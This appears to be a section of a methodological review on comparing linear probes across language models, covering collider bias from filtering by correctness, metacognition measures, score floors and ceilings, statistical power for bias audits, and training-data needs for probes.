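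Discarding correct answers at random to equalise accuracy does not help. A researcher could keep all 175 of the strong model's errors and about 143 of its 825 correct answers, which would lower its accuracy to the weak model's 45%. About 58% of the remaining correct answers would still be to easy questions, so the average would stay at about 0.77.

In the two examples, guessing makes the probe look worse in the less accurate model, while the mix of questions makes it look better. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that probes on larger Qwen3 models generally needed fewer positive examples to detect spam. If they kept, for each model, only the emails that model classified correctly, the smaller models' sets probably included more correct guesses, which would exaggerate the trend. But the larger models' sets probably included more of the difficult emails, which would hide part of it. The models' accuracies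 alone would not show which effect was larger.

Errors vary in kind as well as in difficulty. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three models 4,000 questions from PopQA and collected six answers to each, one by always choosing the most likely next token and five by random sampling. When the first answer was wrong, they checked whether any of the five samples was right. If none was right, they called the error confident when at least four samples repeated it and uncertain when at most two did.

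They then shifted the hidden states in a direction associated with not knowing the answer. The models declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on uncertain errors, but only 2 to 5 points more often on confident ones. An errors-only comparison could therefore differ between two models because one makes more confident errors. Repeated sampling can also help identify lucky guesses, since a guessing model will rarely give the same correct answer every time.

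### Selection bias and over-adjustment

A causal diagram shows why filtering creates a gap in the second example. One arrow runs from the model to correctness, because the strong model is right more often. Two more run from question difficulty, one to correctness and one to the strength of the probe's signal. There is no arrow from the model to the signal, because the probe works equally well in both models.

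Both models receive the same 1,000 questions, so across the full set, difficulty is unrelated to the choice of model. But correctness is a collider, meaning that it has two causes, here the model and the question's difficulty, and selecting on a collider makes its causes related. A question the weak model answered correctly was probably easy, while one the strong model answered correctly could well have been hard. Among correct answers, difficulty therefore differs between the models, and because difficulty affects the signal, the signal differs too. Weighting both models to the same mix of difficulty removes this selection bias, also called collider bias.

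The size of the bias depends on the filter. If the researcher kept only the questions each model got wrong, 82% of the weak model's questions and 86% of the strong model's would be hard. The probe's averages would then be 0.65 and 0.64, almost the same.

Selecting on correctness can also change the apparent relationship between two signals within one model. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, of which it got 75.5% right. They then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether it was correct. The log-probability of the original answer predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.668 across all answers, but only 0.481 among the errors, which is no better than chance. Among the errors, the model's stated confidence still predicted the verdict (0.737), and a probe on the hidden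 state just after the answer predicted it much better (0.958).

There were more than 1,700 errors, so low power does not explain the fall to chance. Log-probability may have predicted the verdict only because both were related to whether the answer was right, which does not vary when every answer is wrong. Selecting only errors could also have hidden a real relationship. If a model was wrong despite a high log-probability, something else probably counted against the answer, and that could also have affected the verdict. Either way, 0.668 describes all answers and 0.481 describes only the wrong ones, so failing to find the effect among a second model's errors would not contradict the result for all answers.

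Adjusting for accuracy causes a different problem when accuracy is part of how the models differ. If better training gives one model knowledge that both raises its accuracy and strengthens the signal the probe reads, comparing the models at equal accuracy removes some of the training's effect. For example, a probe might have an AUROC of 0.80 on one model and 0.70 on another that is 30 percentage points less accurate. If AUROC tends to rise by 0.02 for every 10 points of accuracy across other models, the adjustment would attribute 0.06 of the 0.10 gap to accuracy and leave 0.04.

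Whether to remove the 0.06 depends on the question. Someone choosing a model to monitor cares about the full gap of 0.10, because the probe will perform worse on the second model. Someone asking whether the architectures represent information differently, apart from how much the models know, may want the remaining 0.04. But estimating that figure requires data from the other models. With only two models, a regression line of AUROC on accuracy fits both points perfectly, so accuracy could appear to explain the whole gap.

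### The same problem in human metacognition

Psychologists encountered this problem when they studied metacognition, people's ability to judge their own thinking. A participant makes a series of decisions, such as which of two patterns appeared on a screen, and rates their confidence in each. The type 2 AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUROC of a probe for correctness is computed the same way, with probe scores in place of confidence ratings.

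Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that the same person will appear to have more insight on an easy task than on a hard one. Someone who performs at chance on a two-choice task gets half the answers right by luck, so no amount of insight could separate the correct answers from the errors. As a result, measured insight in two domains can correlate just because performance in them does (*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*).

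The usual correction begins with d′, a measure of how well someone performs the task itself:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the participant answers "B" when B is right, and the false-alarm rate is how often they answer "B" when A is right. The function z converts each proportion to standard deviations on a normal curve. With rates of 84% and 16%, d′ is about 2. This measure assumes that the participant receives noisy evidence on each trial and answers "B" when the evidence for B over A exceeds some threshold.

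The same assumption determines how informative an ideal person's confidence would be. If confidence depends only on how far the evidence is from an unbiased threshold, the type 2 AUROC would be about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and accuracy is 69%, and 0.80 when d′ is 2 and accuracy is 84%. A score of 0.66 is therefore ideal on the harder task but well below ideal on the easier one.

Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal person would produce the confidence ratings the researcher observed. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as a 30% loss of evidence between the decision and the confidence rating.

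This correction can change conclusions about language models. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three models two-choice tasks with at least 10,000 trials each and asked for a confidence rating on every answer. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the type 2 AUROC differed significantly between tasks, in line with d′, but the M-ratio did not. Mistral-Medium-2508 classifying sentences as spoken or written had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek judging the sentiment of reviews.

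One objection to the M-ratio is that it still depends on performance. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) used data from 6,912 people and found that the ratio fell slightly as d′ rose. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures and also found that the M-ratio slightly overcorrects for performance. Moving from the hardest to the easiest condition raised the type 2 AUROC by an average of 2.29 standard deviations and lowered the M-ratio by 0.18. Rahnev still considers the M-ratio a good default but advises using tasks with a d′ above 1, because dividing by a small d′ makes the ratio unstable.

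Near-perfect accuracy also causes problems. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) treated its M-ratios as exploratory partly because the dataset was small and accuracy was near its maximum in several conditions.

Guggenmos also warns that controlling for performance can remove real differences in insight if people who perform better also judge their own performance more accurately. The same over-adjustment can occur with probes.

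The M-ratio is undefined for many experiments on language models because open-ended questions have no options A and B from which to calculate d′. Cacioli used it for such questions in an earlier version of the study but later withdrew those results. The earlier version treated "correct" and "wrong" as the two options, so d′ and meta-d′ came from the same table of counts, which forced their ratio close to 1. Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. This measure adjusts for how common errors are but not for how difficult the questions are, and it ranked the four models in the same order as the AUROC did.

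The M-ratio is also a poor fit for probes. Its calculation assumes an ideal person who uses only the evidence behind the decision, so performance limits how good their confidence can be. The model's performance doesn't limit a probe in this way, because the hidden states can contain the correct answer even when the output is wrong.

The older remedy is to match performance, usually by adjusting the difficulty until each participant reaches the same accuracy. But Guggenmos notes that this mixes easy and hard trials, which inflates measured insight because people can be more confident on trials that are obviously easier. Most question sets for language models also mix easy and hard questions. In the 1,000-question example, a probe that detected only whether a question was easy or hard would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.85 in the weak model and 0.72 in the strong one, despite having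 no information about whether either model knew a particular answer.

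## Tests where the true answer is known

A researcher who probes a real model does not know how strong the signal inside it is, so they cannot tell directly whether a low score comes from the model, the data or the probe. Some studies avoid this problem by generating their own data with a known process. The researchers can then calculate the best score any probe could reach and compare their own score with it.

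### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg sets out a general way to make this comparison using R², the usual score for a probe that predicts a number rather than a class. R² is the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. It is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect probe.

The floor is the highest R² that anyone could get from a set of simple inputs, which the researcher declares in advance. The ceiling is the highest R² that anyone could get from everything the model received. For a target T, simple inputs O and full input I,

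floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T for someone who knows O, and E averages it over all inputs. The gap between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

share of headroom = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A network computes its hidden states from its input, so they cannot contain more information about the target than the input does. This means no probe can score above the ceiling except through sampling error, but a probe can score below the floor, because the hidden states may have lost some of the information in the simple inputs.

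Probes with very different raw scores can recover similar shares of the available headroom. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a measure of each gene's variability. The probe's R² was 0.81 in one dataset and 0.57 in another. But the amount of sequencing per cell already predicted the target with an R² of 0.60 in the first dataset, compared with 0.13 in the second. The probe recovered 57% of the estimated headroom above that baseline in the first dataset and 52% in the second.

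Headroom shrinks if the target stops depending on the hidden quantity that the model has to infer, which raises the floor because the simple inputs are then enough. It also shrinks if the input stops revealing that quantity, which lowers the ceiling because no model could then infer it. Garg varied the two conditions separately in simulated gene data, and headroom was large only when the target depended on the hidden quantity and the input revealed it.

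### Tracing a fall in the score to its cause

Garg's main experiment used small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to perform meta-analysis. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect. Each training example contained 32 simulated studies, and the transformer had to predict the overall effect from each study's estimate xᵢ and sampling variance σᵢ². The true effects also differed between studies, with a variance τ² that the transformer was not given.

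To do this well, a transformer should weight study i by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), which requires inferring τ² from the spread of the estimates. Garg probed for the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The floor is how well the sampling variances alone predict this quantity, and the ceiling is how well the variances and estimates together predict it. Garg wrote the process that generated the data, and so could compute both values exactly by numerical integration.

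Garg then tested the transformers on much noisier studies, in which sampling error made up a median of 71% of a study's total variance, up from 31%. In the largest transformer, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The noisier studies contained less information about τ², so the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of headroom recovered was 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after it. The hidden states still contained about as much of the available information as before, so the lower R² was not evidence that the representation had broken down on unfamiliar data.

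A baseline without a ceiling would not have shown this. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for measuring how much the hidden states add to a probe that already has the simple inputs. In a version of the method with linear probes throughout, that gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, again suggesting that the representation had become worse.

Garg reports the shares only for the largest transformer. Applying the same exact floors and ceilings to the smaller transformers gives a more mixed result.

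| Parameters | R², original data | R², noisier data | Share of headroom, original | Share of headroom, noisier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,537 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 100,225 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 200,193 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 793,601 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Garg trained each size five times, and only the 25,537-parameter transformer's fall is clearly larger than the variation between runs. If that transformer had kept its share of 0.73, its R² on the noisier data would have been about 0.36. Of the total 0.31 fall in R², about 0.24 therefore came from the data and 0.07 from the transformer, a split that could not have been calculated from the raw scores alone.

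Studies of hidden Markov processes also have a known true answer. In these processes, a hidden state changes at random from step to step, and each state makes some symbols more likely than others. Anyone who knows the rules can calculate the exact probability of each state from the symbols so far. Together, these probabilities are called a belief state.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) trained transformers on three such processes of increasing difficulty and probed them for the exact beliefs. The R² was 0.925 on the easy process, 0.849 on the medium one and 0.777 on the hard one. But the transformers had learned all three about equally well, with prediction error about 0.02 nats per token above the theoretical minimum in each case (a nat is a unit of information). The high R² on the easy process was also not good evidence of learning, because trained transformers did not reliably do better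 than untrained ones, and the last four tokens alone predicted the beliefs at least as well as the trained hidden states did.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, the tokens determine the beliefs, so the ceiling on a probe's score is 1. The ceiling is lower when the target is the hidden state itself. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) steered a teacher model between eight hidden states as it wrote, then trained a student model on the text. Even an ideal observer with direct access to the teacher could identify the current state only 76.2% of the time, and the 57.7% achieved by a probe on the student should be judged against that figure.

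Headroom can also be exactly zero. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models long sequences from hidden Markov processes and found that linear probes could read the belief states much better than shuffled or random ones. But in one process, Mess3, the beliefs are a linear function of the next symbol's probabilities. A linear probe would therefore score the same on a model that tracked only those probabilities as on one that tracked the hidden state, however many examples it had.

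### Four published probes against simple baselines

Garg also estimated floors for four well-known sets of probing results, where the true floor is unknown. To do this, Garg trained ordinary classifiers and regressors on simple features of the input that contained no information from a language model, using the published training and test splits where available.

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) read the coordinates of places from Llama-2's hidden states. Garg's features for this target were counts of two- to four-letter sequences in the place names. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) read the board from a model trained on moves in the game Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs. Garg's features recorded who had placed each disc and when, but not the flips. The target was whether statements are true in *The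 Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), and users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). For both, Garg's features were short sequences of words and letters.

| Target | Floor | Probe score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide (R²; Llama-2 7B / 70B) | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
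| Places in the US (R²; 7B / 70B) | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| Places in New York City (R²; 7B / 70B) | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (accuracy, linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty (accuracy, linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth: trained on number comparisons, tested on translations (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
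| User attributes (accuracy) | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | Too little headroom |

The claims about world and US geography held, as did the claim that a truth probe can transfer from one subject to another. The Othello result depends on the labels. A linear probe for black and white discs did worse than a record of who had placed them. Garg trained this probe on fewer positions than the original study used, but the original linear scores of 0.76 to 0.79 are also below the floor. When the labels were relative to the player about to move, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg proposed in 2023, the probe recovered nearly all the headroom.

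The user-attribute scores are weak evidence either way. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself wrote the conversations while playing users with a given age or education, so the wording revealed the answer. A classifier trained on the GPT-3.5 conversations scored only 0.76 to 0.90 on the Llama-2-Chat ones, which suggests that some of the cues came from the writing model's style.

For New York, R² is 0.36 for the 70B model and 0.22 for the 7B model. The 95% interval for the floor runs from 0.29 to 0.37, so the 70B score is inside it and the 7B score is below it. The 70B result is therefore not clear evidence of a city map, and the gap between the two scores does not show that such a map failed to replicate in the 7B model.

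In all of these except Othello, Garg set the ceiling to 1 because predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge that no classifier could learn from the training examples. The positive shares in the table are too small if the true ceiling is lower, and too large if better text features would raise the floor.

### When only some inputs carry the signal

Hai and Li derived a ceiling for another common case, where only some of the examples contain the information the probe is meant to detect. They apply it to auditing models for social bias. A sentence about "the man" or "the woman" has a gender marker, while the same sentence about "the person" does not. Most sentences in ordinary text have no such marker.

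In their model, a fraction α of the examples in each class carries the signal. The hidden states of these marked examples form two Gaussian clusters, one per class, with the same spread. The distance between their centres is s, measured in standard deviations along the direction that separates them best. The remaining examples form a third cluster halfway between, whatever their label. The highest possible AUROC is then

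α²·Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Each term covers one kind of positive–negative pair. With s = 2 and α = 0.3, both examples are marked in 9% of pairs, and the best probe ranks 92% of those correctly. In another 42% of pairs only one example is marked, and it ranks 76% correctly. The other 49% contain no signal, so it gets half of them right. The AUROC is 0.65, compared with 0.92 if every example were marked. Unmarked examples dilute the score much as lucky guesses do.

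A more flexible probe cannot overcome this limit. Under the model's assumptions, the linear score already ranks examples by how strongly the evidence favours one class, and no classifier can improve on that ranking.

Hai and Li then combined the formula with the null variance of the AUROC. When s is small, the best AUROC exceeds 0.5 by about αs/(2√π). With n test examples divided equally between the classes, the null standard deviation is about 1/√(3n). Setting the excess equal to the number of standard deviations that a test requires gives the smallest detectable fraction:

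α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.84. If s = 1, the signal has to be present in about 29% of the examples to be detected when n is 300, and in about 15% when n is 1,200. Halving the smallest detectable fraction takes four times as many examples.

This version of the formula fails when s is large. The best AUROC then approaches 0.5 + α(2 − α)/2, which doesn't depend on s, because even perfect separation between the clusters doesn't help classify unmarked examples. With s = 10 and n = 300, the formula gives a detectable fraction of 3%, but the true minimum is about 9%. With template sentences, all six language models that Hai and Li tested had an s of 8 or more, so the large-s limit applies to those experiments.

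On synthetic data, where s and α were known, the AUROC formula was accurate to within 0.006 in 35 settings when the probe used the true direction between the clusters. Real probes have to learn that direction from examples. In synthetic detection tests, the fraction needed for 50% power was 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum. Since the required n grows with the square of that factor, a study planned from that minimum alone could need four to six times as many examples as planned.

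Hai and Li probed six language models (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) for markers of gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence had a marker, all 24 probes had an AUROC of 1.000, even though the estimated s ranged from 8 to 40. When 30% of sentences had one, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, against a predicted maximum of 0.755. Across the full range of α, the prediction was off by an average of 0.015 for a typical probe and 0.048 for the worst.

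This agreement is only weak evidence that the estimated s can predict how two models will differ. Hai and Li gave the unmarked sentences random labels, so those sentences were unpredictable by construction, and with such large values of s the predicted curve is nearly the same for every model. The experiment does confirm that dilution lowers the AUROC by about the expected amount.

### Underpowered, not unbiased

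Hai and Li's practical rule follows from the detection threshold: an audit too small to find a signal should be reported as underpowered, and its null result should not count as evidence that the model is unbiased.

Suppose an audit has 100 test sentences, 10% of them marked, and the model separates the marked ones perfectly. The best possible AUROC is 0.595, which is also about the score needed for significance at the 5% level. Even an ideal probe on a model that encodes gender perfectly would therefore fail to reach significance about half the time.

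To apply the rule, the researcher first chooses the smallest s that would matter and measures α by counting marked sentences. The formula then gives the best AUROC, A, at that s and α, and the audit needs

n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3(A − 0.5)²)

In the example, this is about 230 test sentences. A trained probe would probably fall short of the maximum, and if its true AUROC were 0.576 instead of 0.595, the audit would need about 360 sentences. If the researcher used cross-validation instead of a single held-out test set, Hai and Li's wider null distribution would nearly double either number.

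If the corpus is too small, the researcher should report that before looking at any probe score. If it is large enough and the probe finds nothing, the researcher can conclude, at that α, that the model probably has no linear signal of the chosen size or larger.

Switching to a more flexible probe after a null result is unlikely to help. Across 72 combinations of model, type of marker and α, Hai and Li detected the signal 69 times with a linear probe, 53 times with a small neural network and 46 times with a kernel method, another nonlinear classifier. The flexible probes needed more than the 300 examples available. A replication that changed the type of probe along with the model could therefore fail because of the probe alone.

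### What carries over to two real models

How useful these methods are for comparing models depends on where the labels come from. If the labels are a property of the input, both models have the same floor and ceiling, so normalising can change how large the difference between them appears but not which one scores higher. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, probes for the dates of news headlines had an R² of 0.56 for Llama-2-7B and 0.75 for Llama-2-70B. Garg's floor was 0.45, so the 70B probe was 0.30 above it and the 7B probe was 0.11 above it.

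If the labels come from the models' behaviour, each model needs its own baseline, because text features may predict one model's errors better than another's. Text features sometimes predict errors nearly as well as hidden states do. Kazei's correctness probe, for example, beat the best prompt-based classifier by at most about 3 percentage points.

The floors also have to be estimated from equal numbers of labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that used only word frequencies detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.836 when trained on 500 labels and 0.904 when trained on about 5,000. A model with fewer usable examples would therefore have a lower estimated floor, and its probe would seem to add more than it does. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), which studied the steps in written reasoning, avoided this by training its text classifiers and probes on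 the same balanced labels and splits. Probes on hidden states did better overall in all three models, although text features were slightly better at recognising steps that break a problem into parts.

The ceiling is harder to estimate, and the error can be large even with simulated data. In Garg's experiment, a linear regression on the full input gave a ceiling of 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82. A linear probe with an R² of 0.60 therefore appeared to recover 95% of the headroom instead of about 73%. If two models have the same floor and ceiling, this mistake inflates both shares by the same factor. With behavioural labels, however, the error in the ceiling could differ between models and create a false gap between their shares.

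Normalising also magnifies sampling error when headroom is small. With a floor of 0.92 and a ceiling of 1, an error of 0.02 in the raw score becomes an error of 0.25 in the share. Among the user-attribute probes, raw scores that differed from the floor by a few points produced shares from −117% to 27%. When headroom is this small, it is better to compare the raw score directly with the floor, as Garg does.

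Hai and Li's formula depends on assumptions that real text often violates. A gender probe trained only on marked sentences also distinguished stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations in supposedly neutral sentences. Its AUROC on this task ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across the six models, so the same "neutral" text contained more usable signal for some models than for others. When the labels partly followed the stereotypes, the AUROC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as α shrank, instead of falling towards 0.5. The separation s also depends on the wording. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, it dropped from 8.3 with template sentences to 2.8 with paraphrases.

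With behavioural labels, α is the share of examples on which the model has any relevant internal signal. This share may differ between models, and the researcher cannot measure it by counting marked sentences. An AUROC of 0.65 could come from a strong signal in 30% of the examples (s = 2) or a weak one in all of them (s ≈ 0.5), so two models with the same score could represent the property quite differently. A lower score on the second model could mean that its signal is weaker or present less often.

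## Experiments that vary data, architecture or seed one at a time

Even when the best possible score is unknown, a researcher can change one part of an experiment at a time. If the score rises when only the probe's training set grows, the old training set was too small. If the score changes when only the model's architecture changes (its number of layers, for example), the architecture is probably the reason. Changing only the architecture is hard, though, because each architecture needs its own training run, and two runs of the same architecture can differ.

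### How much training data a probe needs

A probe trained on too few examples finds a poor direction in the hidden states. A larger test set makes the estimate of that probe's accuracy more precise but does not improve the probe.

Zhu and colleagues made an early attempt to calculate how much data a comparison of two probes requires. The researcher first runs a small pilot and records the gap between the two accuracies. A generalisation bound, which limits how far a probe trained on n examples can fall below the best probe of its type, then gives the training size. They use

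bound = √(2·ln(2|F|/δ) / n)

where |F| is the number of different classifiers the probe could be and δ is the probability that the bound fails, which they set to 10⁻⁸. They choose n so that the bound equals half the pilot gap. If each probe is within that distance of its best possible accuracy, more data should not reverse their order.

To check the recommended sizes, they estimated power by simulation. They repeatedly drew test examples and counted how often McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same examples, found a significant difference. When they compared BERT, an older language model, with a copy they had damaged by training it on scrambled text, about 1,000 training examples gave enough power, and the recommendations ranged from 17,000 to 50,000. When they compared BERT with GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, about 16,000 were enough, and the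 recommendations ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million, depending on the pilot. The required number of examples grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a pilot gap of 0.009 instead of 0.034 made it 14 times larger.

The recommended sizes were always large enough, but this only weakly supports the bound because the calculation contains an error. A weight stored in 32 bits has 2³² possible values, and Zhu and colleagues multiply this by the number of weights, D + 1, to get |F|. The weights vary independently, so |F| should be (2³²)^(D+1). For a hidden state of 768 numbers, a bound of 0.05 requires about 38,000 examples with their value of |F| and about 14 million with the correct one. Zhu and colleagues also kept the training set four times the size of the test set, so their power curves do not separate the effect of training set size from that of test set size.

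A learning curve, which shows the score at several training sizes, avoids these problems. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with 1 to 150 positive examples, because a team monitoring for rare misbehaviour may have only a few. They compared training sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives with sets that had many more negatives. For spam, using 1,750 negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 with 1 to 10 positives, but made no difference with 50 to 150. For dishonesty, using 340 negatives raised it by 0.055 with 1 to 10 positives and by 0.007 with 50 to 150. Two studies with the same small number of positives could therefore differ by about 0.05 just because one had more negatives.

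Tyagi and Heimersheim's finding that larger Qwen3 models need fewer positives was also clearest with 1 to 10 examples. The gap between models can therefore depend on how many positives the probes are trained on. Suppose a probe on a small model scores 0.80 with 5 positives and 0.95 with 100, while a probe on a large model scores 0.90 and 0.96. The gap is 0.10 with 5 positives and 0.01 with 100. The trend is only suggestive, because they used one layer per model and five random splits of the data, and some smaller models did better than larger ones when they tested the spam probes on text messages. The filter on what each model knew could also have affected the trend.

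Even thousands of examples may be too few. Merin tried to read the last digit of a number in a word problem from the hidden state of the prompt's final token, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. To test whether the hidden state contained the digit, Merin made ten copies of a problem that differed only in that digit and subtracted their average hidden state from each one, which removes everything the copies share. On new problems, a probe on what remained identified the digit 91% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 96% in Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers up to four times.

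An ordinary probe uses only one version of each problem. With 5,249 training problems, the best ordinary probes were right 19% of the time for Qwen and 36% for Ouro. These low scores were not due to a missing digit, because the test with ten versions of each problem had found the digit almost as easily in Qwen as in Ouro. That test can't replace an ordinary probe in practice, because it needs all ten versions, but without it, someone comparing the probe scores might wrongly conclude that the digit was barely present in Qwen.

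Both scores were still rising at the largest dataset size, where the last doubling of the data had added 4.4 percentage points for Qwen and 6.0 for Ouro. Merin then trained probes on two larger models with 45,249 problems. The best score for Ouro-2.6B was 31%, up from 22% with 5,249 problems, and the best for Qwen2.5-7B was 52%, up from 43%. The last doubling added less than one point on average.

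The digit is hard to read because changing it moves the final hidden state only slightly, while switching to a different problem moves it much more along the same directions. In Ouro-1.4B, when the prompts were simple additions that differed only in their numbers, an ordinary probe read the digits correctly at least 96% of the time. The number of examples a probe needs therefore depends on how varied the prompts are as well as on the model.

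### A signal beyond the model's own confidence

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) is the most extensive attempt to separate the effects of data, architecture and training. Its probes predict a model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, which is −ln p if the model gave the actual next token a probability p. The model's confidence, the probability of its top choice, already predicts much of this loss, which tends to be high when confidence is low. Anyone monitoring the model can read its confidence from the output, so Carmichael measures how much a probe adds to what confidence already predicts.

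For each model, Carmichael uses linear regression to predict the loss on each token from the model's confidence and the length of the hidden-state vector. A token gets a positive label if its loss is higher than predicted. Carmichael then trains a linear probe to predict these labels from the hidden states of one layer. About half the tokens are positive in every model, however accurate the model is.

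The score is a partial rank correlation between the probe's output and the loss. Carmichael replaces all the variables with their ranks, removes from the probe's output and the loss whatever confidence and vector length can predict linearly, and correlates what is left. With a single control variable z, the partial correlation between x and y is

(r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose the probe's output correlates at 0.50 with the loss, and the model's uncertainty correlates at 0.6 with the probe's output and 0.7 with the loss. The partial correlation between the probe's output and the loss, controlling for uncertainty, is then only 0.14.

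Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw signal, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%. The controls can also change which model scores higher. Qwen 2.5 7B had a higher raw correlation than GPT-2 124M (0.650 against 0.514) but a lower partial correlation (0.240 against 0.289).

The result also depends on which controls the researcher chooses. Adding output entropy as a control, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible tokens, lowered the score to 0.211 for GPT-2 and 0.103 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Carmichael treats scores up to 0.15 as the detection floor, meaning there is no usable signal. Qwen 2.5 7B is well above that floor with the standard controls but falls below it when entropy is added.

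### A training threshold hidden by small error bars

Carmichael's usual training set has 350 tokens per hidden-state dimension, or about 270,000 tokens for GPT-2 124M. That ratio was too low for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has 896 dimensions. Carmichael trained probes on that model with seven amounts of data. The score stayed between 0.145 and 0.153 from 150 to 450 tokens per dimension, then rose to 0.215 at 600, 0.232 at 800 and 0.248 at 1,000.

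At 150 tokens per dimension, the standard deviation over seven probes was only 0.005. A researcher who stopped there would have reported a score near the floor with a very narrow interval. But the probes differed only in their random starting weights and were all trained on the same tokens, so their scores were close together even though they were too low. At 600 tokens per dimension, the standard deviation was 0.020, still small compared with the rise in score of more than 0.06.

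The threshold between 450 and 600 tokens per dimension does not apply to every model. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the probe already scored 0.194 with 68 tokens per dimension and rose only to 0.214 with 350. At 68 per dimension, it had about 350,000 tokens, fewer than the 400,000 at which the probe on the 0.5B model still scored about 0.15. Neither the number of tokens nor the number per dimension predicts when a probe will have enough data, so each model needs its own learning curve.

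The kind of training text can matter more than the amount. Carmichael trained probes on Wikipedia text and tested them on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the Wikipedia-trained probe scored 0.191, while a probe trained on C4 scored −0.029. The Wikipedia-trained probes also scored higher in five of the other six models, all except Phi-3 Mini. Carmichael suggests that web text is so varied that the training labels become too noisy. A replication that trained its probe on C4 would have missed a signal that was present in the model.

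### The Pythia models with low scores

The architectural claim rests mainly on Pythia, a series of models that share a tokeniser and the same training text, the Pile. Carmichael ran the same procedure on eight sizes of Pythia and on a second version of the 1.4B model, trained on the Pile with duplicate documents removed.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Numbers per hidden state | Partial correlation |
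|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 |

The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads scored about 0.10, and the other six scored between 0.21 and 0.38. The low scores, which Carmichael calls a collapse, are still above zero. With shuffled labels, probes on the 1.4B model averaged −0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.036, and the score with real labels exceeded all ten shuffled scores. The low-scoring models fall below a threshold but still score above chance, as several models did in Aamir and Bin Adil's study.

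Carmichael tested several other explanations. No layer in the 410M or 1.4B model had a score comparable with those of the other model sizes. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised their scores on fresh text to only 0.139 and 0.172, respectively. Estimating the effect of confidence from separate documents gave scores of 0.139 for the 1.4B model and 0.263 for the 1B model.

Carmichael also argues that the low-scoring models had enough training data, but the evidence for this varies by model. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which also scored about 0.09, had more than a million training tokens each, about twice what Qwen 2.5 0.5B needed. At the standard ratio, the probe on Pythia-410M had only about 360,000 tokens, fewer than Qwen 2.5 0.5B needed, both in total and per dimension.

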